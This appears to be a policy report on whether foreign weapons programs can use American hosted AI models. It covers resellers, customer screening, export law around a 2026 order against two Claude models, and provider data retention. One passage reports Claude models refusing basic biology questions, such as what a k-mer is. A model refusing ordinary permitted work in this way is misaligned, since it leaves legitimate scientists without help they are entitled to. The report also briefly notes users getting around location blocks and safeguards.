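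Selling openly makes use easier to trace only if the seller monitors its customers. Microsoft knows that ByteDance is its customer, while Anthropic doesn't know who most of the people behind a reseller are. But if Microsoft watches Chinese customers no more closely than others, it may not learn much about what they do with the models. A provider that sold to Chinese companies, checked who they were and watched the riskier uses closely would probably see more than either Microsoft or Anthropic does now. It would also give those companies a better product than they can get from a reseller.

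Critics also worry that bans speed up domestic substitutes, because customers who cannot buy an American model will pay for a Chinese one and so fund its development. This surely happens to some extent, but access has not stopped ByteDance and Tencent from training their own models while buying OpenAI's. Access can also speed up substitutes. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI has complained to Microsoft about Chinese firms distilling its models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, lifting the bans could help Chinese developers at least as much as keeping them does.

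The tradeoff is different for Russia, Iran and North Korea. They have no AI companies close to the frontier, so the bans are less likely to produce a strong domestic rival, and American companies could not legally sell to two of them anyway. Qian's evidence is about China, and there is no comparable study of resale in the other three. Their weapons programs could presumably buy from the same resellers, but they would have to trust a Chinese middleman with their requests.

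## Can AI companies spot a state front company among their customers?

AI companies can catch a front company that is careless or that asks for something unusual. They are much less likely to find a careful one among a million ordinary businesses. The odds improve a lot when a provider closely checks a small group, such as applicants for its most capable biology tools.

The law requires banks to screen their customers, which they have done for decades under the name "know your customer" (KYC). American AI companies must obey sanctions, but otherwise they mostly decide for themselves how much to find out about their business customers.

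### What a provider can check

The simplest check is to confirm that the company exists and that the applicant works there. A provider can ask for a registration number, a company email address or a photo ID. A front company will often pass because it is a registered company.

A company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, is harder to identify, because the registration papers may list only another company or a relative. The United States has no public register of beneficial owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting theirs to its confidential register.

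The provider can also compare the names it has collected with government lists of sanctioned and restricted organisations. This check is cheap and quick, but it finds only organisations that a government has already identified, and common names produce many false matches.

Customers can also easily lie about their purpose. According to Anthropic, the user in China who had Claude review a proposal for an anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector. But the provider can compare even a false statement with what the customer does later. For example, a customer that signed up as a marketing agency but regularly asked about virology would deserve a closer look.

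Customers' behaviour after sign-up seems to have exposed more of the published cases than any check during sign-up. In the chikungunya case, the investigation began with the content of a grant application and the name of the military institute in it, neither of which would have appeared on a sign-up form.

When a business buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company usually vets the customer, because it signs the contract and sends the bills. The model's developer may not know the customer's name or see its requests. Amazon, for example, has told customers of Bedrock, its service for selling models from several developers, that those developers cannot read their prompts. This protects the customers' secrets, but it also prevents the people who best understand how a model could be misused from monitoring its use.

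A reseller, or a software company that builds a model into its own product, adds another layer between the AI company and the user. The cloud company then deals only with the reseller, who alone knows the user. A contract can oblige resellers to screen their customers, but a reseller earns money on every sale and may have little reputation to lose. Unauthorised resellers have no such contract.

### How weapons programs bought equipment

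Weapons programs have long bought through intermediaries, because suppliers and export officials would refuse them under their own names. Iraq did this on a large scale before the 1991 Gulf War. In 1987, an Iraqi-controlled company in London bought Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool manufacturer in Coventry. Matrix Churchill was a real, long-established firm with British staff, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. It sold Iraq computer-controlled lathes under export licences that described civilian uses, and many of the lathes went to arms factories. British intelligence knew a good deal about this, partly because one of the firm's directors was an informant.

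A second Iraqi purchase failed because the seller recognised how its product could be used. In 1988, a trading company near London asked a small Californian manufacturer for capacitors with unusual specifications. The manufacturer realised that they would suit a nuclear detonator and called US Customs. A customs agent posed as an employee of the manufacturer for well over a year, and in March 1990 British officers seized the shipment at Heathrow.

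The network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, used more intermediaries. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for a buyer in Dubai. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the factory's managers thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. American and British intelligence had already penetrated the network by then, and in October 2003 they had a German-owned ship diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers of parts bound for Libya.

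An informant, an alert supplier and a spy agency exposed these purchases, none of them by looking up a company's owners. Two of the three cases also involved a shipment that could be seized.

Buying AI access involves no shipment for customs to inspect, no freight forwarder and no export declaration, and the payments can be as small as a monthly subscription. The provider may also have no reason to question the order, because it sells the same product to everyone, whereas the Californian manufacturer had few customers for such capacitors.

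An AI company can, however, see more of how its product is used than a machine-tool maker can. Matrix Churchill's engineers could not watch what came off every lathe in Iraq, but the provider of a hosted model receives every request. One order by the Moscow purchasing manager who used Claude was for German-made magnetometers, through a distributor in China, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. A supplier would have seen only the manager's emails, which described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, but Anthropic could also read the internal briefings in which the manager stated the real aim. A provider loses this advantage if it has agreed not to keep a customer's requests, or if the customer reaches the model through a cloud company.

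### What American law requires

The US Treasury's 50 percent rule is meant to keep sanctioned organisations from escaping sanctions by trading through subsidiaries. If sanctioned parties together own at least half of a company, directly or through other companies, Americans must treat it as sanctioned, even if it isn't on a sanctions list. Two sanctioned owners with 25% each are enough. The rule counts only ownership, so it doesn't apply to a company just because a sanctioned general runs it.

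The Commerce Department keeps separate lists for export controls. The best known, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that American exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. According to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, the restrictions historically did not cover companies that a listed organisation owned.

Commerce changed this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which covered any company in which organisations on the Entity List or the separate Military End-User List held 50% or more, alone or together. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule copied the Treasury's approach. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the government suspended it for a year in November 2025. The suspension was made under an agreement with China but applied to all countries. The Bureau of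 Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the suspension's end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

In early December 2026, Commerce's lists again cover only the organisations and addresses on them. China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, for example, has been on the Entity List since 2021, along with eleven of its institutes. If the academy set up a wholly owned biotechnology company, the listing would not automatically cover it. A provider could still refuse to serve the company, and Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude it as a Chinese-owned business. But the provider would first have to discover the connection, and the suspension removes one legal reason to look for it.

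In January 2024, Commerce proposed making some of this checking compulsory. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including beneficial owners, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal covered renting computers on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have applied to a business that only sends questions to a hosted model. A November 2026 rule on data centre chips does depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it regulates the supply of computing power.

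Most of the screening that would find a weapons program is voluntary. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that no American law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the chikungunya request, or to tell anyone about it.

### Why a good test can still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 business customers, and 20 of them are fronts for state weapons programs. Its screening catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies may not either.

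The screening flags 18 of the 20 fronts, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,980 customers, or about 10,000 honest businesses. Fronts therefore make up only about 0.2% of the roughly 10,018 flagged customers.

Now suppose the provider applies the same test only to the 5,000 organisations that ask for advanced biology access, 5 of which are fronts.

| Illustrative figures | All business customers | Applicants for advanced biology access |
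|---|---|---|
| Customers screened | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Fronts among them | 20 | 5 |
| Fronts flagged (90%) | 18 | 4.5 on average |
| Honest customers flagged (1%) | about 10,000 | about 50 |
| Share of flagged customers that are fronts | about 0.2% | about 8% |

The test's accuracy is unchanged. The share rises because fronts make up 1 in 1,000 applicants but only 1 in 50,000 of all customers. An 8% chance is still far too low to accuse anyone, but high enough to justify a phone call and a careful look at the application.

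The difference in workload matters at least as much. If each investigation takes five hours, one person would need about 25 years to work through the first list and about seven weeks for the second. A provider could feasibly investigate the second list properly. If it then ran another equally accurate check on the flagged applicants, and the two checks made unrelated mistakes, nearly 90% of those flagged twice would be fronts. If it ran the same two checks on all business customers, only about 14% of those flagged twice would be fronts.

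In practice, the mistakes would be related, because a front that has prepared convincing papers for one check has probably prepared them for the next. A 90% detection rate is also optimistic against an opponent with a government's resources. A lower rate would worsen the results in both columns, but the smaller group would still have the advantage.

A more basic limitation is that a narrow gate only catches fronts that try to go through it. In the example, the other 15 never apply and could use the ordinary service for code, translation and paperwork.

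### Gates around biology

OpenAI has set up several such checks. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. The form asks applicants to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, with a named person in charge, and they must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Through a separate programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, select institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks weaponisation requests and monitors use.

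OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics on predicting what RNA sequences do. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI gave qualified American businesses access in April 2026. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* later announced access for vetted developers and US government partners who work on defence against biological threats, and eligible organisations worldwide got access in September.

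Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners but uses a lighter check for its ordinary subscription plan for scientists. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution must verify their status and can then add the other researchers. Anthropic therefore relies on one person to vouch for the rest.

Checks like OpenAI's should stop a shell company with a rented office and no scientific record. They are much weaker against a real institute where some of the staff work for a weapons program, because such an institute has real scientists and publications, and virology is its actual mission. Scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, might have filled in parts of the form truthfully.

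Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that to judge whether research belongs to a weapons program, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a program. A military connection proves little by itself, since the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. A provider could plausibly make these checks for 50 applicants, perhaps with a government's help in assessing whether the country has a weapons program, but it could not make them for 10,000.

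### What DNA companies do

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Many of the largest belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. Its members compare each order with databases of dangerous organisms and also screen the customer. Most orders match nothing worrying, so staff can spend their time on the few that do, checking whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order and a suitable laboratory.

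AI companies try to screen requests with filters that flag dangerous topics, much as DNA companies screen orders, but a DNA order is much easier to classify than a conversation. A DNA order is an exact sequence that a computer can compare with the genome of a known virus. There is no similar reference for a request to improve a grant application or fix some code. The DNA company also ships a physical product to an address, and the customer may be unable to continue without it. A scientist whom an AI company turns away can usually do the work more slowly or use another model.

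The two industries share some weaknesses. A respectable institute with a plausible project is likely to pass customer screening in either one, and the consortium's rules bind only its members.

### What screening costs honest customers

AI companies' caution already hinders biologists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus once refused to explain what a *k*-mer is, a basic term in genetics for a short stretch of DNA. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples that the older Opus 5 and several open-weight models answered. To reduce such errors, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

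These refusals come from content filters, and they are a good argument for checking customers. A filter that has no information about the user has to treat a hospital virologist and a weapons scientist alike. If the provider has verified the virologist, it can relax the filter for that customer.

Monitoring customers' requests raises a stronger privacy objection than asking customers to fill in a form. Drug companies have good commercial reasons to keep a provider from reading their research, and stored identity documents and requests can leak. Requiring every business to hand over identity documents and accept monitoring would be hard to justify when more than 99% of the alarms would be false, as in the example above. Requiring this for access to the riskiest biology capabilities is easier to defend, because fewer people would give up privacy and the provider would learn more from each of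 them.

A large provider can pay a few specialists to review thousands of applications for advanced biology access, but a small one might prefer not to offer that access at all because of the cost.

The hardest objection to answer is that access restrictions exclude scientists in poorer countries. OpenAI's conditions suit a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department, and for its first five months GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States. A university laboratory in Tanzania, where chikungunya was first identified, has as good a reason to study the virus as anyone, but it may have no one to put in charge of insider risk. One expert who spoke anonymously to Gounder thought Anthropic's biological cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around location blocks for help that their American and European colleagues already had.

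Turning these scientists away also weakens security, because it pushes some of them towards resellers. Providers could accept other evidence in place of a compliance department. For example, a research funder that already inspects the laboratories it pays for could vouch for them at little extra cost.

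## Can export law keep a hosted model away from foreign states?

The US government can use export law to cut foreign users off from a hosted model within hours. It did this in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the government withdrew the order 18 days later. Lawyers still disagree about whether using a model on someone else's server is an export. A rule aimed at weapons programs would have a clearer legal basis, but providers would first have to identify which customers are weapons programs.

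### What the law already covers

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, including certain machine tools, toxins and computer chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer.

An item that isn't on the control list can still need a licence because of its end use. An exporter that knows an ordinary pump or computer is going to a foreign chemical or biological weapons program needs a licence to send it anywhere in the world. A similar rule covers nuclear weapons, with exceptions for some close allies. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware that such a use is highly probable, and it can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

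These controls apply to items, but users of a hosted model never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A provider could argue that answering questions is a service too.

A separate rule on "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, closes much of this gap. Without a licence, they may not support foreign work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if nothing crosses a border. Support includes performing a service that they know may help such work. Commerce has applied the same kind of restriction to advanced Chinese chipmaking, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how it refined that restriction in 2023 to avoid unintended effects. On a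 plain reading, the weapons rule already forbids an American company to run a model for a customer that it knows to be a foreign biological weapons program. But such a program can use a front company to hide its identity from the provider.

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so giving controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in California is treated much like sending them to China. The export regulations also exclude published information, which is why scientific papers and downloadable model weights can generally cross borders freely. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exclusion for Fable 5 because so many people had access to it. That argument looks weak for the model itself, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not get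 a copy.

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to put AI models on the export control list. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also directed cloud companies to ask foreign customers who trained such a model on rented American computers whether they meant to export it.

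The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the announcement as a decision not to enforce certain new requirements. In June 2026, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* still referred to the entry for model weights as unenforced.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little to restrict foreign users of a hosted model, because the weights stay on the provider's servers while people use it. It would have mattered more to a company that wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre or sell a copy to a foreign government.

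### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government review certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

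At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government was concerned about a reported weakness in the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, but the letter did not explain this. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

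Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and privately. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

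Under the regulations, citizens and lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons. Anthropic could have kept serving them if it had known which users they were, but a phone number or bank card doesn't show citizenship, and a driving licence usually doesn't either. Many people also used the models through other companies' software, where Anthropic could not identify them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

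Anthropic objected that the problem was too narrow to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process was transparent and set out in law. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again. Reddie quotes the letter, which also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Within two weeks, the government had switched from sorting individuals by nationality to approving whole organisations, at least for Mythos 5.

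Lutnick lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

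### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things an export control might cover: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. A control on them would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, but not ordinary users, who never handle them.

Controls on use are the most doubtful. For users inside the United States, the government has to show that Anthropic "releases" its technology when it lets a foreign national type in a question. According to Harvard Law Review, this is a considerable stretch. When Commerce revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release if the access doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answer but not its weights, source code or design.

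The government could reply that users can copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to approximate source code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison isn't perfect, since Chinese companies have distilled Claude on a large scale. Even so, distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the risk might justify controls on customers who collect answers in bulk, but hardly on someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

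The government has a better argument for controlling a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that technical information can be controlled whether a person or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute researchers who wrote the article worked with a specialist in the State Department's separate rules on military technology, and asked models from four leading American developers plain questions. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

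On this view the provider is the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so the provider could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information would cover many answers but not all, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and it gives the result to one person rather than the public.

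This argument supports controlling particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered two entire models. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about how reliable the filters were.

The letter had other legal problems. It cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, but that power doesn't settle whether using a model is an export. It did not rely on the rules for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

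Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers the suit's most consequential argument to be the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance. The doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling.

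A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 also supports the critics' argument. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein points out that the House thought this necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet.

The dispute makes little practical difference for Iran and North Korea, since sanctions already bar American companies from selling them almost any service. It matters much more for China and for countries under no sanctions. Sanctions law can cover services directly, so it might be an easier way to restrict use in those countries, but Congress has barred the president from using the main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argues that this protects a model's answers.

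### Did the order work?

Judged by speed, the order worked. An official can stop a hosted model from serving foreigners in an evening, even on doubtful legal authority, if the company would rather comply than risk prosecution. The order also gave the government leverage, as Anthropic's promises about future models show. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

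The restriction probably had almost no effect on weapons programs. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so nobody could have come to depend on it. A scientist who lost access could switch the same day to an older Claude model or to another company's model. To keep frontier models from a state weapons program, the government would have to restrict every comparable model, and for much longer, which would burden everyone else far more.

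Nationality is also a poor way to identify a weapons program. A rule that bars foreign persons would exclude a Norwegian hospital as well as a North Korean missile designer. It would still allow access by a permanent resident who works for a foreign intelligence service, or by a front company incorporated in Delaware, though not by the company's foreign staff.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order did lasting harm by showing foreign customers that they could lose access to American models overnight. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the order explains the advertising much better than it explains the model's development. But foreign banks and ministries now have a good reason to keep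 a downloadable model in reserve. If many do, American providers will see less of the world's AI use, including any weapons-related use.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents. The problem was still serious because, as Rozenshtein points out, a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

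A nationality rule might work for a product with a few dozen vetted customers, as Mythos 5 had. Defence contractors already check the nationality of employees who handle controlled designs. But a service with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect proof of citizenship from all of them. Resellers who already supply other people's identities would presumably supply American ones too.

### What a rule aimed at weapons would require

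The Commerce Department could leave most users unrestricted and require providers to look for customers who work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It already does something similar for chips. Under a 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, an exporter must describe how the buyer will screen out prohibited remote users, including weapons programs, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other places, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

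For a hosted model, a comparable rule would probably require a provider to:

- establish who its business customers are and who owns them
- ask what customers want the riskiest capabilities for
- keep requests long enough to investigate warning signs
- stop serving a suspected weapons program, or apply for a licence
- report what it found to the government

Retaining customers' requests would be unpopular. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 before the order, to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and admitted that this had real downsides with customers. A drug company that pays for a service with no retention would have to accept retention or some other check. If a cloud company sold access to the model, it would have to do the screening itself or share information that it now keeps from the model's developer.

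An export rule could focus on sensitive answers or on suspicious customers. According to Just Security, an expert can take hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and the answer also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. A model can't do this reliably for every reply. Limiting the rule to the most sensitive weapons topics would make the task smaller, but it would miss the translation, budgeting and ordinary programming that make up much of a weapons program's work. A rule about customers would cover that work, because even translating an invoice is forbidden if the provider knows the translation is for a foreign biological weapons program.

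The restriction on US persons already covers knowing support, so the most useful addition might be guidance on how thoroughly a provider must investigate. A rule that punishes only knowing support gives companies a reason not to investigate, despite the ban on deliberate ignorance. Commerce could reduce that incentive by promising not to penalise a provider that followed set checks and promptly reported what it found. Just Security makes a related case for strict expectations in the most sensitive fields and looser ones elsewhere, because no filter will catch everything.

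Reddie warns that rules about use turn companies into gatekeepers who must judge their customers' intentions, even though their commercial interests may conflict with that role. Providers would make mistakes, and a scientist they refused would need a way to appeal. The government would also have to share some of what it knows about weapons programs, since no company can establish on its own that a foreign institute belongs to one.

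### New bills and rules since June

None of the measures since June clearly settles whether a foreign customer needs a licence to use a hosted model. The Senate does not appear to have passed the Remote Access Security Act. In late June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with customers who rent advanced chips.

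In September, senators were also negotiating a broader bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a power could replace June's improvised order with a proper procedure. Rasser wants such a procedure to include milder remedies, so that a narrow fault in the safeguards would lead to a repair and closer monitoring instead of a worldwide shutdown.

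The Commerce Department's November rule on data centre chips applies only to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company might conceivably use a hosted model heavily enough to trigger the rule, but a few dozen scientists asking for help with papers and code almost certainly would not.

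## Would a secret program risk using a foreign AI service?

A well-run secret program would probably keep its core work off a foreign AI service, because the provider can read the requests and the provider's government can demand them. Its staff may still use such a service for translation, code and paperwork, with or without permission. Even these ordinary requests can expose the program, since someone who reads many of them together can often work out what the organisation is doing.

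### What the provider learns

Before asking a first question, a customer usually has to open an account and give the provider a name, an email address, a phone number and a means of payment. Each connection then reveals an internet address and the time. OpenAI calls account, billing and usage records "system data" and treats them separately from the content of requests. Business customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but not their system data.

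Encryption protects a request on its way to the provider, but the provider's computers must decrypt it to answer. Uploaded files often reveal more than the question does. For example, a budget spreadsheet may name the institute, its staff and its suppliers. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, can reveal even more because it sends the provider whatever it reads as it works, which might be a whole folder of code.

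Automated systems check each exchange for signs of misuse, and some also compare exchanges over time. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and similar patterns only by analyzing many requests together. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping all requests to its most capable models for 30 days.

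| | Anthropic | OpenAI's service for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them |
| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days if the law or preventing harm requires it |
| With a no-retention contract | Not stored, with exceptions | Not stored, with exceptions |

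Anthropic also keeps a flagged conversation's safety scores for up to seven years, so a record that the conversation looked suspicious can remain for five years after the conversation itself is deleted.

Some business customers have a contract for "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their requests after processing them. Both companies offer this only to customers they have approved, and the exceptions are considerable. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes uploaded files, large batches of requests and code that the model runs on Anthropic's servers from zero retention. Whatever the contract says, Anthropic may also keep flagged content for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Its most capable models are generally unavailable under the older form of the contract.

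Banks and other regulated businesses objected to the 30-day rule, and both companies designed alternatives. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic has to review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that sends OpenAI the category and severity of an alert but never shows its staff the content.

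These arrangements suit a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but they would work much less well if the whole organisation were a front, because the warning could go to the people it was about. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, but it must give written notice in advance under its terms, which would alert the suspect. The approval process is therefore very important, because it may be the provider's best chance to examine the customer.

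### How harmless questions add up

Suppose a hotel group is secretly planning a ski resort. Five employees each ask a model for help with a different task: translating a Slovenian land registry form, working on a spreadsheet of snowfall records for a single valley, writing a polite letter to a forestry office, calculating how many people a chairlift can carry in an hour, and estimating how big a kitchen a 200-room hotel needs. None of them mentions a resort, but anyone who read the five requests together could guess the project and the valley, and the billing details would identify the company.

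Clues accumulate quickly. As a rough example, suppose 1 in 10,000 customers is planning a ski resort, and each of these requests is ten times as likely to come from such a customer as from anyone else. After one request, the probability that the customer is planning a resort is still only about 0.1%. After four it is about 50%, and after five about 91%. The real figure would be lower because the clues overlap. People who ask about snowfall are also more likely to ask about chairlifts. Still, combining clues is one of the few ways to reduce the false alarms that any single check produces.

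The provider has to know that the requests belong together, which is easy when they come from one company's account. Someone also has to be looking for ski resorts. Automated systems search for particular kinds of misuse, such as hacking and biological weapons, and could easily miss a project they weren't built to find. An intelligence agency that obtained the same records could search them for whatever interested it, perhaps after a tip from another source.

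### From the provider to a government

The most ordinary route to a user's prompts is a court order. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, so American police need a warrant to get them. In one case, investigators knew what a suspect had typed into ChatGPT but not who the suspect was, and they obtained a warrant for OpenAI to hand over the account. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could probably also list every account used to enter a particular prompt.

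Government requests for content from AI companies are rare but growing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts. These counts exclude American national security orders, which companies report only in broad ranges, such as Anthropic's 0 to 99 for 2024.

For a foreign weapons program, the more relevant law is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets American intelligence agencies compel communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The companies are not allowed to tell the people concerned. Agencies use the law on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. The government guide *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* includes weapons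 proliferators among the adversaries the law helps to counter.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued under a court approval from March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that it can continue until 17 March 2027. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that, without a renewal, agencies would generally need a separate order for each target. To get one, they would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A government weapons scientist would often meet that test, but the agency would first have to know about the scientist.

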